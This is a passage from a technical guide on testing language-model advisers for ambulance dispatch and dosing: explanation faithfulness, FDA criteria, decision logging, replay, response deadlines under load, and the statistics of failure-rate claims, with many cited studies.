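*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* summarises work by Van Dort and Heuss (2026), who traced the citation process inside a model that answers from retrieved documents. They found that the decision to attach a citation was separable from whether the cited passage was the source of the statement. The model can therefore attach a suitable citation to a statement it took from elsewhere.

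The models in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's legal test could argue soundly for either party, so a convincing argument for one party is weak evidence about why a model chose it.

Testers can look for unfaithful explanations by changing the input. If a misleading label, like the one in Malacaria and Zhang's test, changes an adviser's recommendation but the explanation doesn't mention the label, the explanation has left out a cause. Testers should report how often explanations omit a cue that changed the recommendation, after allowing for changes that occur at random. They should also change each fact that the explanation cites. If the recommendation never changes in response, the fact probably mattered less than the explanation implied. An adviser that passes these tests may still fail to mention influential cues that the testers didn't try.

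An unfaithful explanation can still be useful as a list of claims to check. The doctor can find out that the patient's clearance is 35 without knowing how the model arrived at "full dose". But even when the stated grounds support the advice for one patient, they don't show what the adviser will recommend for the next, because something other than those grounds may have produced the recommendation.

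### The US test for reviewable advice

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. The law exempts decision-support software that meets four criteria. The FDA interprets these in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance dated 29 January. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support a health professional's judgement without replacing it. Fourth, it must be intended to let the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

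For software to meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use and patients, the inputs and their required quality, and how the developer built and validated the algorithm. The output should give the relevant facts about the patient and point out missing or unexpected inputs. The agency also wants the professional to understand how the logic applied to this patient, for example how her data match a guideline's criteria. The dosing screen could do this by showing the passage, the creatinine result, the formula and the threshold. Software that doesn't meet the criterion remains a device and may need the agency's clearance or approval.

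The FDA says software for critical, time-sensitive decisions doesn't meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have enough time to review the basis for its recommendation. It adds that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently. In one example, software that predicts a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events can avoid enforcement, but software that predicts an event within the next 24 hours can't. The law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the agency hasn't said where the cutoff is.

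The FDA's doubts about urgent decisions are reasonable. A dispatcher who spends ten seconds on a recommendation can read about 40 words, which isn't enough to review a clinical guideline. She can compare a bed count and a drive time with their limits, provided the medical director has approved the rules and someone has tested the program beforehand. This review is weaker than the one the FDA describes, because she relies on other people's work for most of the recommendation's basis.

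The ambulance service can measure whether dispatchers' checks work by planting errors in simulated calls, such as an outdated bed count or an overlooked stroke sign, and counting how many they catch at their normal speed. The test also gives the share of bad recommendations that staff miss, which the service needs to set its failure limits.

### What the record must contain

EU law requires high-risk systems to log events but leaves most of the contents to the provider, so the buyer should specify them. An adequate record of one recommendation has these fields:

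- the case, the time and a separate number for every attempt, including retries and timeouts;
- the complete input, with the standing instructions, the retrieved passages and their editions, and each data value with its time;
- the configuration, including the model version that answered, the settings that the software actually sent and any random seed;
- every tool call in order, with its arguments, result and errors;
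- the model's raw output, and the recommendation that the software extracted from it;
- the result of each check, with the version of the rules;
- what the person saw, what she decided and when.

*Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) analysed 2,957 recorded runs of agents on invented financial cases. Some of the records were incomplete or wrong. When the software couldn't extract a decision from the output, it entered a default such as "investigate", and the record didn't distinguish these defaults from real decisions. The logs for Anthropic's models gave the temperature as zero, although the requests had omitted that setting. For cases where decisions changed, the software had rewritten the logs with empty lists of tool results, so nobody could use them to check whether the evidence supported the output.

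Repeated runs won't expose tool calls missing from the records. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian deleted the first tool call, and then all the tool calls, from the records of 48 runs. The repeats still agreed perfectly, because every record had lost the same thing. A check for required tools detected the deletions in only 24 runs, since the other 24 didn't require any. Comparing the records with a second log, written by the component that ran the tools, exposed the deletions in all 48. A hospital should keep both kinds of log and compare them automatically.

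The record must also be easy to search. In *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026), a language model audited 44 trading-strategy runs with a fixed number of lookups. When links connected the files by stage of work, the model found all the evidence it was asked for, and the researchers could replay all 44 decisions. When the same files were unorganised, it found 43% of the evidence, and the researchers could replay none of the decisions. A human auditor with more time might do better, but would still have to work out which file belonged to which step.

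### Three grades of replay

Suppliers use "reproducible" for at least three different abilities.

| Grade | What the investigator does | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Stored answer | Reads the record | What the adviser told the doctor |
| Same recommendation | Runs the saved input again, several times, and compares the recommendations | How often this configuration gives that advice |
| Every bit | Runs it again and compares the complete output and its logits | That the configuration can reproduce the output exactly |

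After an accident, the stored answer matters most. If the adviser recommended a full dose in March and a reduced one in a June rerun, the patient still received the full dose. The rerun shows whether the March advice was typical.

A rerun has to use the saved data and tool results, but the model may request something it didn't request the first time, so the investigator needs a rule for calls with no saved result. *Reliable Before Profitable* avoids this problem by keeping the model's saved proposal and rerunning only the programs that checked it. This suits advisers in which a program makes the final decision, but it can't show whether the model would make the same proposal again. A bit-for-bit replay requires deterministic serving, usually on the same software and type of hardware.

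A model can repeat a recommendation without basing it on the same evidence. In July 2026, Khatchadourian ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of 100 invented financial cases. On average, 95% of Terra's runs and 94% of Sonnet's matched the most common decision for their case, but only 52% and 45% matched the most common full sequence of tool calls, including inputs and results. Many of the differences may be harmless, such as new wording in a note to a colleague. But in one case, Sonnet called the same tools in the same order and recommended "escalate" all three times, even though two runs found an entry describing 50 earlier cases and the third, using a different search term, found nothing.

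### A finance study that requires identical text

Khatchadourian and Franco argue in *LLM Output Drift* (November 2025) that banks need the strictest kind of repeatability. They tested five models on three tasks: answering questions about three banks' annual reports, writing client summaries in a fixed format, and turning questions into database queries in SQL. They report 480 runs, 16 for each combination of model, task and temperature.

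The table gives the main measure, which is the share of outputs whose text is identical. A separate measure of factual drift requires the same citations but allows numbers to differ by up to 5%, a limit based on what auditors treat as material. Totals from the database queries also had to be within 5% of the known figure.

| Model | Reports, temperature 0 | Reports, 0.2 | SQL, 0 | Summaries, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
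| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| Granite-3-8B | 100% | 88% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75% | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium | 56% | 25% | 100% | 88% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Khatchadourian and Franco argue that auditors must be able to reproduce a decision months or years later. They conclude that banks should use models of 7 to 8 billion parameters at temperature zero for regulated work, and they classify the 120-billion-parameter model as non-compliant. They also recommend keeping complete logs and comparing two providers before launch.

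The results don't support such a general conclusion about size. The study included only one model with 120 billion parameters and ran it on one provider's servers, so it can't separate the effect of size from that of the serving software. Thinking Machines Lab got 1,000 identical answers from a model with 235 billion parameters by changing the kernels. The perfect scores are also uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for 16 identical outputs out of 16 extends down to 81%.

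Requiring identical text is also stricter than the audit argument justifies. The study quotes regulators calling for "consistent and traceable decision-making" and "proper documentation of AI system outcomes". A bank can document an outcome by storing it, and it can test consistency by comparing decisions. The 5% tolerance, however, is too loose for a calculated total, since a figure of $100 million could be wrong by $5 million and still pass. A program can recompute the total and check the figure with almost no tolerance.

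### Checking which model answered

A stored output doesn't prove that the model named in the record produced it, because the provider might have switched to a cheaper version without telling the hospital. Rerunning the request may not reproduce the same text because of rounding differences, but an outside examiner who has the model's weights can still check whether the named model produced the output.

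The examiner gives the named model the saved input and output, and computes in one pass which token the model would have chosen at each position. Each position uses the recorded text as its context, so an early difference doesn't affect later comparisons. If the original answer was sampled, the examiner also needs the seed and the sampling method.

Suppose rounding changes one token in 10,000, while a cheaper substitute would produce a different token at 2% of positions. In a 500-token answer, the examiner would expect 0.05 mismatches from the named model and ten from the substitute. If the examiner flags answers with three or more mismatches, they would wrongly flag an honest provider about once in 50,000 answers and miss the substitute about 0.3% of the time. The rates in this example are invented, so the examiner would first have to measure real ones on several types of hardware. Detecting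 a substitute very similar to the named model would also require a much longer text.

For a closed model, only the provider or an examiner with access to the weights can run this test, and the provider must also release any hidden reasoning tokens. Without that access, the hospital can send the same set of cases every week and check whether the answers shift. A shift would show that something had changed, but not which model was running.

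## Setting a response deadline and testing it

A well-grounded recommendation is useless to the dispatcher if it arrives after she has sent the ambulance elsewhere. Because language models can take much longer on some requests than on others, a deadline requirement has to cover the slowest answers.

### Why some answers take longer

An adviser's response time includes the time the request spends in a queue, the time the server takes to process the prompt and generate the answer, and the time for any tool calls and retries.

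When an answer is long, generating it usually takes most of the response time. *ADTGuard* (2026), a paper on a safety filter, includes timings for a model without the filter. When the prompt grew from 128 to 2,048 tokens, the time to the first token rose from 25 to 203 milliseconds, but the time for a complete 1,024-token answer rose only from 18.9 to 19.8 seconds. With a 1,000-token prompt, shortening the answer from 1,024 to 512 tokens cut the total time from 19.3 to 9.6 seconds.

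*Lightweight Scheduling Policies for Continuously Batched LLM Serving Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that a server can measure a prompt's length when the request arrives but often can't determine how long the answer will be. Reasoning adds to this uncertainty. At the speed in those timings, about 53 tokens per second, 300 hidden reasoning tokens take about six seconds and 10,000 take more than three minutes.

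Each tool call adds the tool's running time and gives the model more text to read. Long sessions can also slow an adviser, because the software usually resends the whole conversation with every call. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus, 2026) measured this slowdown in language models that control a humanoid robot. In one early run without caching, Claude's response time rose from 17.6 seconds near the start of the session to 85.0 seconds near the end.

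Response time also depends on other users' requests. Processing more requests in one batch lets the server produce more tokens in total, but each request may wait longer. *Metronome* (2026), a paper on real-time serving, notes that once a server is at capacity, admitting another session slows down every session.

### Averages, percentiles, maximums and bounds

Suppliers can describe response time in four ways, and only one of them rules out a late answer.

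| Statement | What it means for the next request | Available for a hosted model? |
|---|---|---|
| Mean: 6 seconds on average | Little, since a few answers may take minutes | Yes, for the test period |
| Percentile: 99% within 20 seconds | A 1% chance of a later answer, if conditions stay the same | Yes, for the test period |
| Measured maximum: the slowest of 300 took 18 seconds | A slower answer is still possible | Yes, for the test period |
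| Proven bound: never over 20 seconds under stated assumptions | No late answer while the assumptions hold | No |

A buyer can't prove an upper limit on a hosted model's response time because the provider controls how requests are queued and batched, and the network adds delays. The provider can promise a limit and pay compensation for exceeding it, but compensation wouldn't get the dispatcher an answer any sooner.

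The robot measurements show why a typical response time isn't enough. Times are in seconds per command and include tool calls and waits caused by the providers' rate limits.

| Model | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.4 | 13.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.9 | 9.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.9 | 8.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, run locally | 1.26 | 1.66 |

GPT-4o-mini had the lowest median response time of the three cloud models but also the highest 95th percentile. Gemini would have been the better choice for a nine-second deadline. None of the four models tested could respond within the 500 milliseconds that the benchmark allowed for stopping the robot when its camera failed. Bajrami and colleagues recommend leaving such stops to an ordinary program on the robot. Newer models may be faster, but a buyer can repeat the comparison with them.

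The percentile should depend on how much harm a late answer can do. *MLPerf Automotive* (Shojaei, Djurdjevic et al., 2025), a benchmark for computers in cars, uses the 99.9th percentile for driving tasks such as detecting objects. It uses the 90th for Llama-3.1 8B, which handles in-car information and entertainment, because that task isn't safety-critical. Testing time also influenced the choice of 99.9%. A higher percentile needs more measurements, which would have lengthened a test from about a day to weeks. If the ambulance service set its requirement at 90%, up to 1,000 of its 10,000 yearly requests could be answered late. At 99% the limit is 100, and at 99.9% it is 10.

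Even if a deadline is set at the slowest response time measured in testing, rather than at a percentile, a model can still miss it in use. In *Agentic Driving Coach*, Prahlad, Fan and Kim (2026) built a simulated coach that warns a driver or brakes the car. They ran each of three Llama 3 models 300 times and set each model's deadline at its slowest time: 186 milliseconds for the smallest model, 250 for the middle one and 613 for the largest. The models still missed some deadlines in the driving simulation. The researchers attribute this to the overhead of the surrounding program, the frequent requests, and longer processing when the car's speed and the driver's behaviour were changing.

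Some misses would be likely even under identical conditions. If 301 runs are equally likely to come in any order of speed, the last one has a 1 in 301 chance of being the slowest. The coach called its model every 100 milliseconds, so at that rate it would miss the deadline about every 30 seconds.

### From the decision to a tested deadline

1. Derive the deadline from the decision. Suppose the ambulance crew sends its report 90 seconds before it is ready to drive off. The dispatcher needs up to 15 seconds to open the report and press the request key, and 20 to read the recommendation and decide. If the screen shows the fallback, she needs another 30 to phone the hospital. This leaves 25 seconds for the adviser, so the 20-second limit has a margin of five.

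2. Start the clock when the evidence arrives. The 20 seconds run from the request key, but the crew has been waiting since it sent the report. The service should record both times, because a fast adviser can't make up for reports that nobody opens. Many speed tests start the clock even later. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Scientific Paper Search* (2026), for example, starts its timer just before the software sends the request and excludes a warm-up request. This is a fair way to compare computers, but it leaves out delays that the crew would notice.

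3. Choose a fallback that is ready before the request goes out and doesn't depend on the model or its server. It should be the action that does the least harm when nobody has examined the case, which may not be the most common one. In the ambulance service's plan, the separate entry for suspected strokes serves this purpose.

4. Enforce the deadline in software outside the model. The timer that brings up the fallback has to run separately, because the model can't reliably stop itself. In the robot tests, Gemini once called the "stop" tool hundreds of times without ever finishing its reply. Bajrami and colleagues then limited each command to 20 tool calls, and the limit took effect on 21 more commands. With a hosted model, the timer provides the only firm guarantee: that the dispatcher will have something to act on within 20 seconds.

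5. Test at peak load. Replay the requests of the busiest hour at their original times, whether or not the earlier answers have arrived. A tester who waits for each answer before sending the next request reduces the load just when the server slows down. If the server is overloaded, it can also refuse some requests immediately. *SLOs-Serve* (2025) does this with requests that it can't finish on time and sends them to a fallback. The dispatcher then gets the fallback after one second instead of 20, which leaves her more time to phone.

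6. Score the action that is actually taken. For each test case, record whether the dispatcher received the adviser's recommendation or the fallback, and judge that. Reporting accuracy and speed separately can make an adviser look much more useful than it is.

### When the late answers are the valuable ones

Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, measured this problem in a simulated laboratory. A model receives one, three or five noisy measurements of an optical fibre or a batch of quantum dots (tiny semiconductor particles). In the main tests, it must accept or reject the sample before a deadline. If the answer is late or unusable, the software rejects the sample.

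Accepting a good sample earns 1 point, accepting a bad one loses 1 and rejecting earns 0, apart from a tiny handling cost. The researchers defined how the samples vary, so they could calculate the probability p that a given sample was good. On average, accepting that sample earns 2p − 1 points more than rejecting it. An answer of "reject" adds nothing, however fast it arrives, because the fallback would also have rejected the sample.

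Claude Haiku 5.5 made the decisions in a fast mode, where it answered directly, and a thinking mode, where it could reason first. Without a deadline, thinking mode did better. On 1,200 decisions that included the option to keep working on the sample, it fell an average of 0.057 points short of the best choice, compared with 0.268 for fast mode. Most of fast mode's losses came from choosing to continue when no time was left.

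To estimate what thinking is worth under a deadline, a buyer might multiply the share of answers that arrive on time by the average value of an answer. Barazandeh and colleagues give an example in which this goes wrong. All answers are valid, half are on time, and the average gain over the fallback is 0.2, so the prediction is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. But the on-time answers gain only 0.05 on average and the late ones 0.35. The delivered value is therefore 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, a quarter of the prediction. In general,

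predicted value − delivered value = π × t × (1 − t) × (v_late − v_on)

where π is the share of valid answers, t is the share of those that arrive on time, and v_late and v_on are the average gains of late and on-time answers. In the example, this gives 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.075. The gap disappears if late and on-time answers are worth the same, or if all the answers are on time.

The researchers then recorded one fast and one thinking answer to each of 1,200 new accept-or-reject decisions and applied a 2.1-second deadline to the recorded arrival times. Because the answers stayed the same, any loss had to come from the deadline. The last two columns show the results averaged over groups of similar decisions.

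| Mode | On time | Gain, on-time answers | Gain, late answers | Predicted value | Delivered value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 96% | 0.050 | 0.044 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| Thinking | 45% | 0.051 | 0.251 | 0.047 | 0.023 |

In thinking mode, answers that missed the deadline were worth about five times as much as those that met it, and 96% of those that met it used no reasoning tokens. Thinking mode delivered less than half as much value as fast mode, although the prediction was that the two would be equal. Without the grouping, the prediction for thinking mode would have been 0.073, about three times too high.

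A repeat with 300 new decisions found the same kind of gap, but this time thinking mode delivered slightly more than fast mode, possibly by chance. The overestimate is therefore better established than the ranking of the two modes. The reasoning itself may not have made the late answers valuable, since the model may have reasoned longer about cases where more was at stake.

The direction of the error depends on the fallback. When the researchers rescored the same answers on the assumption that the software accepts a sample when the answer is late, the separate figures understated the advantage of thinking at deadlines of four and six seconds. A supplier's figures for one fallback may therefore not apply to another.

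The results for Claude Sonnet 5.5 were weaker. Without a deadline, it fell 0.062 points short in fast mode and 0.047 with thinking. Extending the deadline from 2.1 to 60 seconds increased the advantage of thinking by 0.015 points, compared with 0.118 in a similar test with Haiku. Chance could explain both of Sonnet's differences. About 87% of its thinking answers already met the 2.1-second deadline, so extending it could help less.

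A wrong estimate also doesn't always lead to a wrong purchase. Barazandeh and colleagues used both methods to choose among six combinations of model and settings, for different deadlines and sample values. The two methods led to different results in only 4 of 42 situations, and none of those differences was clearly more than chance. But a laboratory that used the simpler method could expect far more benefit than it would get.

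In the same study, the results depended heavily on when timing started. Timed from when the software sent the request, 98.8% of Haiku's fast answers arrived within 2.1 seconds. In another test, timed from when the measurement became available, only 3.5% did. Most of the difference came from the researchers' own program, which kept requests at least six seconds apart. A hospital's software could add similar delays if it queues requests to stay within a provider's rate limit.

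### How load uses up the time

Barazandeh and colleagues also ran Qwen3-8B on a single GPU with a 45-second deadline. They sent requests in simultaneous bursts and raised the number per burst from 8 to 56. The share of answers in thinking mode that were valid and on time fell from 79.2% to 1.4%, or one in 72.

| Average for a thinking answer | 8 requests | 56 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Wait before the first token | 2.1 s | 10.0 s |
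| Time to generate the answer | 37.3 s | 77.4 s |
| Total | 39.4 s | 87.4 s |
| Speed of each answer, tokens per second | 35.8 | 17.4 |
| Output of the whole server, tokens per second | 140 | 438 |

An engineer who looked only at the bottom row would conclude that the server performed three times as well under load. For each user, however, the speed halved. An answer of n tokens meets the deadline s only if

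n ≤ r × (s − t₀)

where r is the speed of that answer and t₀ is the wait before its first token. With the averages in the table, the longest answer that fits into 45 seconds falls from about 1,500 tokens to about 600. The median thinking answer in the large bursts had about 1,260. The formula is only a rough guide: it predicts that 11% of the answers would be on time under heavy load, many more than actually were.

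Fast answers were only seven tokens long and all met the deadline, taking an average of 14.2 seconds in the large bursts. Simultaneous requests are a harsh test, and an earlier trial with up to 56 simulated laboratories, none using thinking, hadn't fully loaded the GPU. But an ambulance service can get a similar burst after a motorway crash, when late advice would affect the most patients.

### What a response-time proof can cover

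An organisation that runs its own model can cap the length of answers, limit the batch and decide who goes first. With these controls, it can derive an upper limit for the response time, as Tsai (2026), in *Trusted Floors Under Untrusted Learners*, does for a server that reserves capacity for priority requests. The limit is

T ≤ s_max × (1 + ⌈B / C⌉)

Here s_max is the longest time the server takes to process a request once it has started, C is the number of requests it processes at once, and B is the number of priority requests it admits in each time window. The brackets mean rounding up. In the worst case, a new priority request arrives when the server is already processing C requests, and waits up to s_max for one to finish. The server then processes at most B priority requests, including the new one, in groups of C. With C = 4, B = 4 and s_max = 0.66 seconds, the limit is 0.66 × 2 = 1.32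 seconds.

The result depends on these assumptions:

- The server admits at most B priority requests per window, and unfinished ones from earlier windows never push the number waiting above B.
- It starts every waiting priority request before any other request.
- No request, priority or not, takes longer than s_max once it has started.
- The server has enough capacity for B requests per window, each lasting s_max.

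The assumption about s_max is the weakest. Tsai set it at 0.66 seconds from measurements of answers of about 16 tokens, and the slowest priority request in 40 test runs took 0.60 seconds. But requests in a batch slow one another down, and Tsai doesn't claim that 0.66 seconds is a proven worst case. The formula is therefore a proof only if something else guarantees s_max. None of the 2,880 priority requests in the 40 runs missed the 1.82-second deadline, whereas 86% to 94% missed it without the reservation.

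The guarantee also covers only requests the server admits. When Tsai replayed a record of real, bursty traffic, the server turned away a third of the priority requests because they exceeded the reserved number. In the ambulance service, dispatchers whose requests were turned away would get the fallback, so the service should count these cases as well as late responses.

The limit is much longer for long answers. On Tsai's hardware, a full batch took about 183 + 14.9 × L milliseconds for answers of L tokens. For 256 tokens this is about four seconds, so the limit is about eight seconds. To guarantee a response within 20 seconds in the same way, the ambulance service would have to cap each answer at roughly 650 tokens, including any hidden reasoning. In practice the cap would have to be lower, because these are typical times, not maximums.

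Tsai also describes a fuller analysis by Marref, Tarmissi and Chaibi, which proves that a single GPU will meet deadlines for the first token and each later one. It assumes a worst-case answer length and processing time for every request. When Tsai adapted its admission test to his own server with a safe setting, the test admitted no requests when the deadline was 1.2 seconds or less. Planning for the worst case can therefore leave a server idle even when it could have met most of its deadlines.

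### Getting an answer sooner

Shorter reasoning saves time, but cutting off the output can ruin the answer. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured accuracy with different limits on output length. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, the model used 290 on average and scored 93%. With a limit of 256, it used 235, or 19% fewer, and scored 52%. Raising the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 did not change the score and hardly changed the average length.

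A program may also be unable to read an answer that stops halfway. In *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026), only 3 of 90 structured outputs were valid under tight limits. A rule that made the model close its output in time raised this to 90 of 90, but the outputs contained less information.

Asking the model to be brief can lower its average response time but can't guarantee that it meets a deadline. In *EdgeReasoning* (2025), a 14-billion-parameter model asked to keep to 128 tokens used about half as many as usual, with similar accuracy, but still four times as many as when the software cut it off at 128. Some reasoning may also be unnecessary. Barazandeh and colleagues found no gain in Haiku's decisions when they raised its thinking effort from low to high, although the 99th-percentile response time rose from 8.6 to 14.2 seconds.

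A smaller model generates each token faster but may give worse advice. The smallest model in the driving study was the fastest, but it gave wrong instructions and the simulated car didn't stop at the stop sign. In the robot tests, the local Qwen model broke the safety rules 156 times in 500 commands. In the same set-up, Claude broke them 4 times and Gemini never did.

The best model can change with the deadline. Barazandeh and colleagues tested models on a set of decisions that included many difficult ones. With a deadline of 2.1 seconds, Sonnet in fast mode delivered the most value, at 0.284 points per decision. The larger Opus 5.5 delivered 0.047 because most of its answers were late. When the researchers counted its late answers too, it delivered 0.454. With deadlines of four seconds or more, a faster version of Opus that cost twice as much per token delivered the most value.

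An adviser could also show part of its answer early. *Protect* (2025), a system that screens text and images for harmful content, outputs its verdict before its explanation. The verdict takes a median of 65 milliseconds for text, and other software acts on it without waiting for the explanation. The ambulance adviser could likewise name the hospital before explaining why. But the dispatcher would then act before she could check the reasons, and if the explanation revealed a mistake, the ambulance might already be on its way. The verifier should at least check the hospital before its name appears.

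A service can also request a fast answer and a thinking answer at the same time, and use the fast one only if the thinking answer is late. When Barazandeh and colleagues applied this rule to recorded answers, it scored 0.0077 points more per decision than the better single mode, at 1.78 times the cost of thinking alone. In a live test, the gain could have been due to chance. The fast answer has to pass the same checks as the thinking answer, or the service will get its least reliable advice when the server is busiest.

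Some decisions must be made too quickly for any of these methods. Zakerian's *When Do LLM Agents Help?* (2026) describes a system that assigns computing tasks from self-driving cars to nearby servers. An ordinary program assigns every task, and language models only adjust its rules from time to time. If new rules arrive late, the program keeps using the old ones. The models improved the results only slightly when urgent tasks suddenly increased, and not at all under steady load.

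## Deciding whether the evidence is enough, and when to test again

Each test described so far produces a count, such as no infeasible recommendations in 300 cases. Before the ambulance service approves its adviser, it has to work out how high the true failure rate could still be, and for which calls. It also needs to know which later changes would invalidate the result.

### How a count becomes a claim

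If an adviser fails in a share p of cases and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is 5%. Solving for n gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

A test of 299 cases with no failures supports the claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and a test of 2,995 supports a claim of below 0.1%. After n cases with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. A test can also allow some failures if it includes more cases.

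| Failures allowed | Upper bound | Cases needed for "below 1%" | Cases needed for "below 0.1%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 473 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 628 | about 6,290 |
| 4 | 9.2/n | 913 | about 9,150 |

A good adviser is more likely to pass the larger tests. One with a true failure rate of 0.2% has a 55% chance of getting through 299 cases without a failure, but a 96% chance of having at most four failures in 913. The service has to choose the row before the test starts, because adding cases until the bound looks good raises a bad adviser's chance of passing above 5%.

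### Thirty cases run ten times

Testing 30 cases ten times each can miss failures that testing 300 different cases would probably reveal. Suppose a dosing adviser always gets the dose wrong for 5% of patients. A random sample of 30 patients has a 21% chance of including none of those affected, and repeating the runs doesn't change that. With 300 different patients, the chance of including none is about one in five million. A supplier that sees no failure in the repeated runs may still report 300 clean results and claim a failure rate below 1%.

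Statisticians call such related results clustered. If the testers run each of N cases m times, the runs are worth about as much as this many independent ones:

N × m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the results of two runs of the same case. For 30 cases run ten times each, the formula gives an effective sample size of 300 if ρ is 0, 55 if it is 0.5 and 30 if it is 1. We can't estimate ρ from a test without failures, because every result is the same. The safe choice is to assume ρ is 1, which gives a sample size of 30 and an upper bound of about 10% on the failure rate.

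Different cases can form clusters too, such as several paraphrases of one report or patients treated under the same ward's routines. In their study of repeated runs, Bellibatlu and colleagues used 50 clinical tasks from five families of similar tasks. To allow for the similarity, they recomputed the flip rates many times on randomly drawn sets of whole families and took an interval from the results. They warn that this interval is little more than the range of the family rates when the agents wrote orders in only two or three families, as happened in three of the four set-ups. Likewise, a hospital that tests an adviser on 1,000 patients from two wards learns mostly about those two wards.

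### A bound holds only for the cases sampled

Suppose a dosing adviser fails on 0.2% of daytime requests and 3% of night-time requests. If a fifth of the requests come at night, it fails on 0.76% of all requests and meets a limit of 1%. If the hospital reorganises its shifts and half the requests come at night, the failure rate rises to 1.6%, even though the adviser has not changed.

Software engineers call the mix of requests a system receives its operational profile. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to language models in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*. They define reliability as the probability that a model completes its next n tasks without a failure when the tasks arrive in a stated mix. If the tasks are independent and the model succeeds at each with probability θ, this probability is θⁿ.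 A model that succeeds 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of completing 100 tasks without a failure.

The mix of tasks can matter more for one model than for another. GPT-4o answered 91% of yes-or-no questions about short passages correctly, but only 55% of multiple-choice questions from a high-school reading test. Its expected accuracy is 87% if 90% of the tasks are of the easier kind, and 59% if 90% are of the harder kind. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90% and 84%, so the same shift would lower its expected accuracy by only about five points.

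Besides reweighting scores, the team's method, HIP-LLM, uses results on one type of task to improve the estimate for related types. It also lets assessors state their prior beliefs as ranges, so its estimate is also a range. The evidence that this improves accuracy is weak. In a simulation with 1,900 answers and a true reliability of 58.6%, a simple model that treated each type of task separately was off by 1.3 percentage points with the wrong mix of tasks and by 0.8 with the right one. HIP-LLM's estimates, with the right mix, were off by 0.4 to 1.2 points. In a larger simulation, the published HIP-LLM medians lie outside their own 90% intervals in two of three settings, so some of those figures must be wrong.

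The method also assumes that each task starts in a fresh session, which excludes advisers that remember earlier conversations. In the experiments, the mix of request types came from the sizes of the test sets, not from real use. For live systems, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues suggest collecting logs, sorting the requests into types, counting each type and updating the counts regularly. The ambulance service already tests on a sample of last year's calls, so it only needs to check each month whether the mix has shifted.

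### Failure rates that testing can't establish

Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no practical amount of testing can show that software meets the targets for life-critical systems such as flight controls. They considered a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that just meets it runs for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure, which is far too little data for a precise estimate.

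The two NASA researchers also rejected two shortcuts. The first is to plot how the failure rate falls as engineers remove bugs and extrapolate the curve, but finding the last bug that matters would take tens or hundreds of thousands of years. The second is to have separate teams write versions of the program and let the versions vote, but the calculated benefit depends on the versions failing independently, which no feasible experiment can show at such low rates. An adviser and its verifier may not fail independently either. If the model proposes an infeasible hospital in 1% of cases and the verifier, when tested separately, misses 1% of bad proposals, the share of cases in which an infeasible proposal gets through may be higher than 0.01%, because an ambiguous report can mislead both.

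Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time before the first failure is 1.14 million years for a system that handles ten inputs per second, but 1.3 years for one that handles one input per day. An adviser is slow in this sense, since the ambulance service sends about 27 requests a day. But they add that someone must also decide whether each answer is correct. For an adviser, this is usually the expensive part of testing.

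Later writers have mostly accepted the limits of testing and debated how to respond. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, agree that the requirements for the most critical software are often near or beyond the state of the art. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the reliability levels that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest". Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, also accepts that testing alone gives too weak a bound for avionics, but questions whether the software itself needs to be so reliable. This challenge is fair where something else can stop a software failure from causing an accident. More analysis on paper is a poor substitute for such a safeguard. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators'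 plight*, observes that the expensive analyses behind claims that accidents will be very rare often turn out to be wrong.

These limits affect advisers at failure rates well above one in a billion. The ambulance service derived its feasibility limit of one in 1,000 by accepting one harmed patient every five years. If it accepted only one every 5,000 years, the limit would be one in a million, and the test would need three million clean cases. At five minutes per case, clinicians would spend 250,000 hours judging them. A program could check beds and drive times in all three million cases, but the service has only 10,000 real calls a year, and invented calls contain only the difficulties their writers thought of.

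Testing can therefore support limits of about 1% or 0.1% for most advisers. If an organisation needs fewer accidents than those limits imply, it has to reduce the share of bad recommendations that people miss or the harm that each one causes. For example, having a dispatcher phone the hospital before the ambulance leaves can improve safety more than running another thousand test cases.

### Pass, fail or inconclusive

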